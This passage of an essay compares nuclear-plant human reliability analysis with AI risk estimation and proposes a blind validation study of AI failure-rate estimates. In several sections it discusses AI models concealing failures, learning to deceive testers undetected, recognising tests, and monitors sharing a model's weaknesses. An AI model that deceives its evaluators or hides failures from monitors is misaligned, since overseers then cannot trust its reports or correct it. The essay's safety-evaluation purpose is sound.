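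Evaluators can also repeat the same conditions and change one thing at a time, which researchers could seldom do with crews. Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong file in 1 run out of 1,000, a misleading error message raises this to 10 in 1,000, and a very long conversation raises it to 5 in 1,000. SPAR-H, which multiplies the effects of bad conditions, would predict 50 in 1,000 for both together. The evaluator can test that combination, and if the result is 200 in 1,000, multiplying was wrong. About 25,000 runs would measure even the lowest of these rates with a standard error of 20%. Multipliers for AI could therefore come from experiments, whereas SPAR-H's developers had to guess theirs. But evaluators still have to think of a condition like the misleading error message before they can test it, just as an ATHEANA team has to think of the stuck gauge.

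Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity and read its written reasoning, while the Halden staff could only watch and interview the crews. It is unclear how much this extra access helps. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, warn that the decisions of autonomous systems can be so hard to interpret that the usual checks may not be enough to demonstrate safety. The ATHEANA and MERMOS teams also found at Halden that a good explanation may not lead to a good estimate of the failure probability.

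### Differences that hurt

Fourteen crews with the same employer and procedures split evenly over the damaged steam generator in the hard tube rupture. Copies of one model are much more alike, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. The Halden crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed later recovered because they received new information. When one copy of a model checks another's work, it usually has the same information and weaknesses, so an analyst should not expect a similar recovery.

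AI companies also replace their models within months, and the Halden study took about seven years from start to final report. A failure rate measured that slowly would describe a model that had already been replaced. Evidence about the analysts stays useful for longer. If a method gave estimates that were too low for three models in a row, that would be a good reason to distrust its estimate for the fourth.

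The AI failures that people fear most have no recorded rate. The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI notes that reliability engineers usually have years of failure data and detailed models of what causes accidents, while AI companies have benchmarks. Kirwan's encouraging result came from mostly routine tasks with known error counts, so it does not show that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The finding that analysts disagree does apply to AI, and in the American study they disagreed most about the least likely failure.

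Finally, a model might conceal its failures. The same engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If a developer catches a model deceiving its testers and trains it until it passes the test, the training may have removed the deception or taught the model to deceive without being caught. The second outcome turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Human reliability analysis cannot help here because it excludes sabotage. Every nuclear finding based on an observed failure rate depends on the assumption that the people observed were not trying to mislead the observers.

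The unfavourable nuclear findings therefore apply to AI better than Kirwan's favourable one does. The argument from analogy holds for rare or concealed failures, but not for common, easily recognised ones, because developers can count those.

### Why nuclear regulators kept the numbers

The NRC kept using HEPs after these studies. It paid for better methods and later funded a review of how one of them, IDHEAS-ECA, adjusts HEPs for working conditions. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules that would make more use of risk assessment (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The agency can use uncertain numbers because it does not base its decisions on them alone.

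Many nuclear safety rules are older than PRA, which later supplemented them. In a vote on risk-informed regulation, the NRC (1999) described how earlier regulators had relied on experience, testing and expert judgement, and named the traditional system's caution ("what if we are wrong") as one of its main strengths.

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) fits with other safety requirements when an operator wants to change a plant's licence. The change must comply with existing regulations unless the operator is requesting an exemption. It must also preserve several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, and increase risk only slightly. The operator must monitor the effects afterwards. The PRA is mainly evidence that the increase in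 risk is small.

In an invented example, a plant's owner wants to replace an automatic safety action with a manual one. The action is needed in an accident expected once in 10,000 years, and the core will be damaged if the crew fails. The change therefore raises the frequency of core damage by about 0.0001 × HEP a year.

| HEP | Added core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
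| 0.005 | 5 in 10 million a year | Considers it without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 0.05 | 5 in a million a year | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 0.5 | 5 in 100,000 a year | Would not normally consider it |

A tenfold disagreement about the HEP moves the request into another row. The NRC therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the plant repeats the calculation with other reasonable assumptions and shows that the result generally stays in the same row. If it does not, the plant can add safeguards or monitoring, or redesign the change so that the uncertain number no longer matters, for example by keeping the automatic action for accidents that leave the crew little time.

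The NRC calls the boundaries between the rows "indicative values only" and examines a request more closely the nearer the request is to a boundary. Only the regulator has this flexibility, so when a plant is allowed to approve its own changes, it cannot exceed a limit and still decide that it has met the guideline.

HEPs also help plants decide which human actions to improve first. If one action contributes forty times as much risk as another, it still ranks higher even if its HEP is ten times too high. An error that large could easily reverse the order of actions with similar contributions. The NRC warns that cautious assumptions in one part of a PRA can distort such rankings.

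Layers of protection cover what the PRA leaves out, such as the effect of a company's management on risk, which the NRC says nobody can yet calculate. A containment building can hold back radioactive material even after an accident that no analyst thought of.

A weakness of the guide is that it treats uncertainty about an HEP as uncertainty about an input, which the analyst expresses as a range of values, and considers the average of such ranges adequate for comparison with the limits. But the range expresses one analyst's beliefs, assuming the model is right, and another team's range might not overlap with it. The guide separately lists the choice of a model of human performance as a source of uncertainty, and calls for sensitivity analysis of that choice. Varying the HEP only within one analyst's range would miss much of the disagreement that the simulator studies found.

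### Whether AI has the same supports

AI developers could copy the sensitivity analysis immediately. They could recalculate the risk with the highest credible number of attackers, or assuming that the model recognises its tests, and publish whether their conclusion changes.

Layers of protection are harder to copy. The NRC wants backup systems that work on different principles or come from different manufacturers, so that one cause cannot disable them all. An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the answers, and have another model monitor the conversations. If the filter and the monitor are built from that same model, one weakness could defeat all three. Protections outside the company are more independent. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, does not depend on whether a chatbot refused to help. If a developer lets anyone download the model, outside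 protections may be the only ones left.

Nuclear plants' PRAs also follow a consensus standard and go through outside peer review under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, so NRC staff can concentrate on the main assumptions and the problems the reviewers found. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a start, but they are voluntary and have no agreed standard. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Developers are therefore in the position of a plant that approves its own changes, and the NRC allows such plants the least flexibility.

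Monitoring may be the only support that is stronger for AI, because a company can record what its model does and withdraw the model within hours. Monitoring this way works for failures that are frequent and mild at first. The NRC wants monitoring to reveal a decline long before it endangers the public, but a model that conceals its failures might give no such warning.

An estimate of AI risk has fewer supports around it than a human error probability (HEP) does in a nuclear plant, so it should carry less weight in a decision, even if the two are equally accurate.

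### Practices worth adopting

A developer or regulator who needs a probability should get estimates from several teams. If each team is as accurate as Kirwan's analysts and errors follow the bell curve assumed earlier, the geometric mean of four independent estimates would be within a factor of ten of the truth about 97% of the time, compared with 72% for one estimate. If half the variance in the teams' errors came from a shared source, such as the same misleading briefing, the figure would be about 83%. The teams should therefore work from the original evidence instead of the developer's own risk report, and finish before they see one another's estimates. A panel of language models should include different models for the same reason.

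The developer should publish every team's estimate and reasoning, including the outliers, because an average hides disagreement. It would also help to state what the developer would decide if the highest estimate were correct.

Each team should check whether its numbers are reasonable. For human error, the NRC suggests comparing events by the time available, the complexity of the decisions and tasks, and the number of things that make the task harder. For misuse of AI, a team could compare scenarios by how many skills the attacker lacks, how many steps have to succeed, and how many chances there are to stop the attack. If a scenario with eight difficult steps gets nearly the same probability as one with two, something is probably wrong. The NRC suspects that some Halden teams neglected this check because they were busy absorbing detailed information, so it would be sensible to give the check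 to someone who did not do the calculation.

A claim that a method is conservative needs evidence, because the same method can be cautious about one part of the risk and optimistic about another, as ASEP was at Halden. Testing a model with its safeguards removed, for example, avoids giving the safeguards too much credit, but the risk estimate can still be too low if the testers are less skilled than real attackers.

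The NRC also recommends describing each point on a rating scale, so that analysts mean the same thing by "high" stress. AI companies could define terms such as "very unlikely" in the same way, with almost no effort.

### A blind test of AI risk estimates

These practices would make estimates easier to examine, but only a comparison with real results can show whether they are accurate. A validation study modelled on Halden could work as follows:

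1. Organisers choose about thirty possible failures of a model that is about to be released, with expected rates from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10,000. They define each one exactly. Examples are an agent deleting files it was told to keep, or a monitor missing sabotage that testers planted.
2. At least four teams apply each estimation method without contact with one another. The organisers also record a simple baseline, which is the previous model's failure rate wherever one exists.
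3. For each failure, every team submits a probability, a 90% range, and a short account of how the failure would happen. The organisers seal these predictions.
4. Testers who have not seen the predictions run the model and count the failures. They count some of them in real use after the release, in case the model behaves differently in tests.
5. Assessors put the teams' accounts into common terms before they learn the results, and then compare both the numbers and the accounts with what happened.
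6. The organisers publish everything and repeat the study with the next model.

Using several teams for each method would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. Comparing the accounts matters because a team can get the right number for the wrong reason. Dang, Massaiu and colleagues gave this comparison priority in *Quantitative results of the HRA empirical study*, partly because there were too few failures to judge the methods by counts alone. An AI study would have far better counts, so it could give more weight to the numbers.

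There is no accepted pass mark for such a study, but the following would be reasonable to start with.

| What to check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Calibration of a team's 90% ranges | At least 24 of 30 contain the measured rate |
| Bias on the ten most frequent failures | The team underestimates no more than eight |
| Consistency of a method | Teams using it are usually within a factor of ten of one another |
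| Value of the analysis | Its average error is smaller than the baseline's |

If a team's ranges were correct 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have less than a 3% chance of scoring below 24. A team that was equally likely to guess too high or too low would have only about a 1% chance of underestimating at least nine of the ten most frequent failures. The comparison with the baseline matters because a team could pass the other checks by copying the previous model's results and giving wide ranges.

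The study could only test rates that somebody can measure, so passing it would not show that a team can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Failing it would be more informative, because if a team cannot predict a rate of 1 in 100 to within a factor of ten, there is little reason to believe its estimate of 1 in a million.

The study need not involve many new tests, because it could use those AI companies already run before releasing their models. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* includes the advantages of joining an existing study among its lessons. The analysis would take more work. Teams testing IDHEAS needed about 38 hours per event. At that rate, four teams analysing thirty failures would need 4,560 hours for each method, or roughly two and a half years of one person's work. A first round with ten failures would take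 a third of that, but it could only identify teams that were badly overconfident.

### Objections

Some AI safety researchers think this effort would be better spent on other work. Joshua Clymer expects safety cases to help mainly by clarifying researchers' thinking, and considers ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company a better use of time. Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe, and doubts that companies would slow down if they could not make the case. Greenblatt would prefer reports that describe the risks and evidence that makes danger easy to see. Buck Shlegeris thinks researchers pay too much attention to situations where companies are willing to accept burdensome safety measures.

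The nuclear studies can't be used to answer these objections, because they tested estimates of human error, not whether safety cases prevent accidents. The objections are convincing against long documents whose purpose is to defend a release. They are weaker against testing the estimates, since a report on risk also has to judge how likely harm is, and someone should check whether its writers can do that. Independent teams would also have less reason than the developer to want a low number. But Greenblatt's doubt about companies applies here too. If a high estimate would not change anyone's decision, the work is largely wasted, so the developer should commit beforehand to how it will respond to one.

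A different objection is that the risk is already so high that better estimates are unnecessary. The engineer writing for MIRI cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had decided to leave the project if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Either survey figure is more than 10,000 times that limit, so it would still exceed the limit even if it were a hundred times too high.

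The arithmetic is right, and it shows that a rough estimate can be enough when it is far from the limit. But the survey figure is an untested judgement about an event with no precedent, and it covers the whole field, so a regulator cannot use it to decide which model to stop. Anyone who accepts the figure has a strong reason for caution without waiting for a validation study. A regulator choosing between two models, or between two safeguards for the same model, would still need estimates with measured errors.
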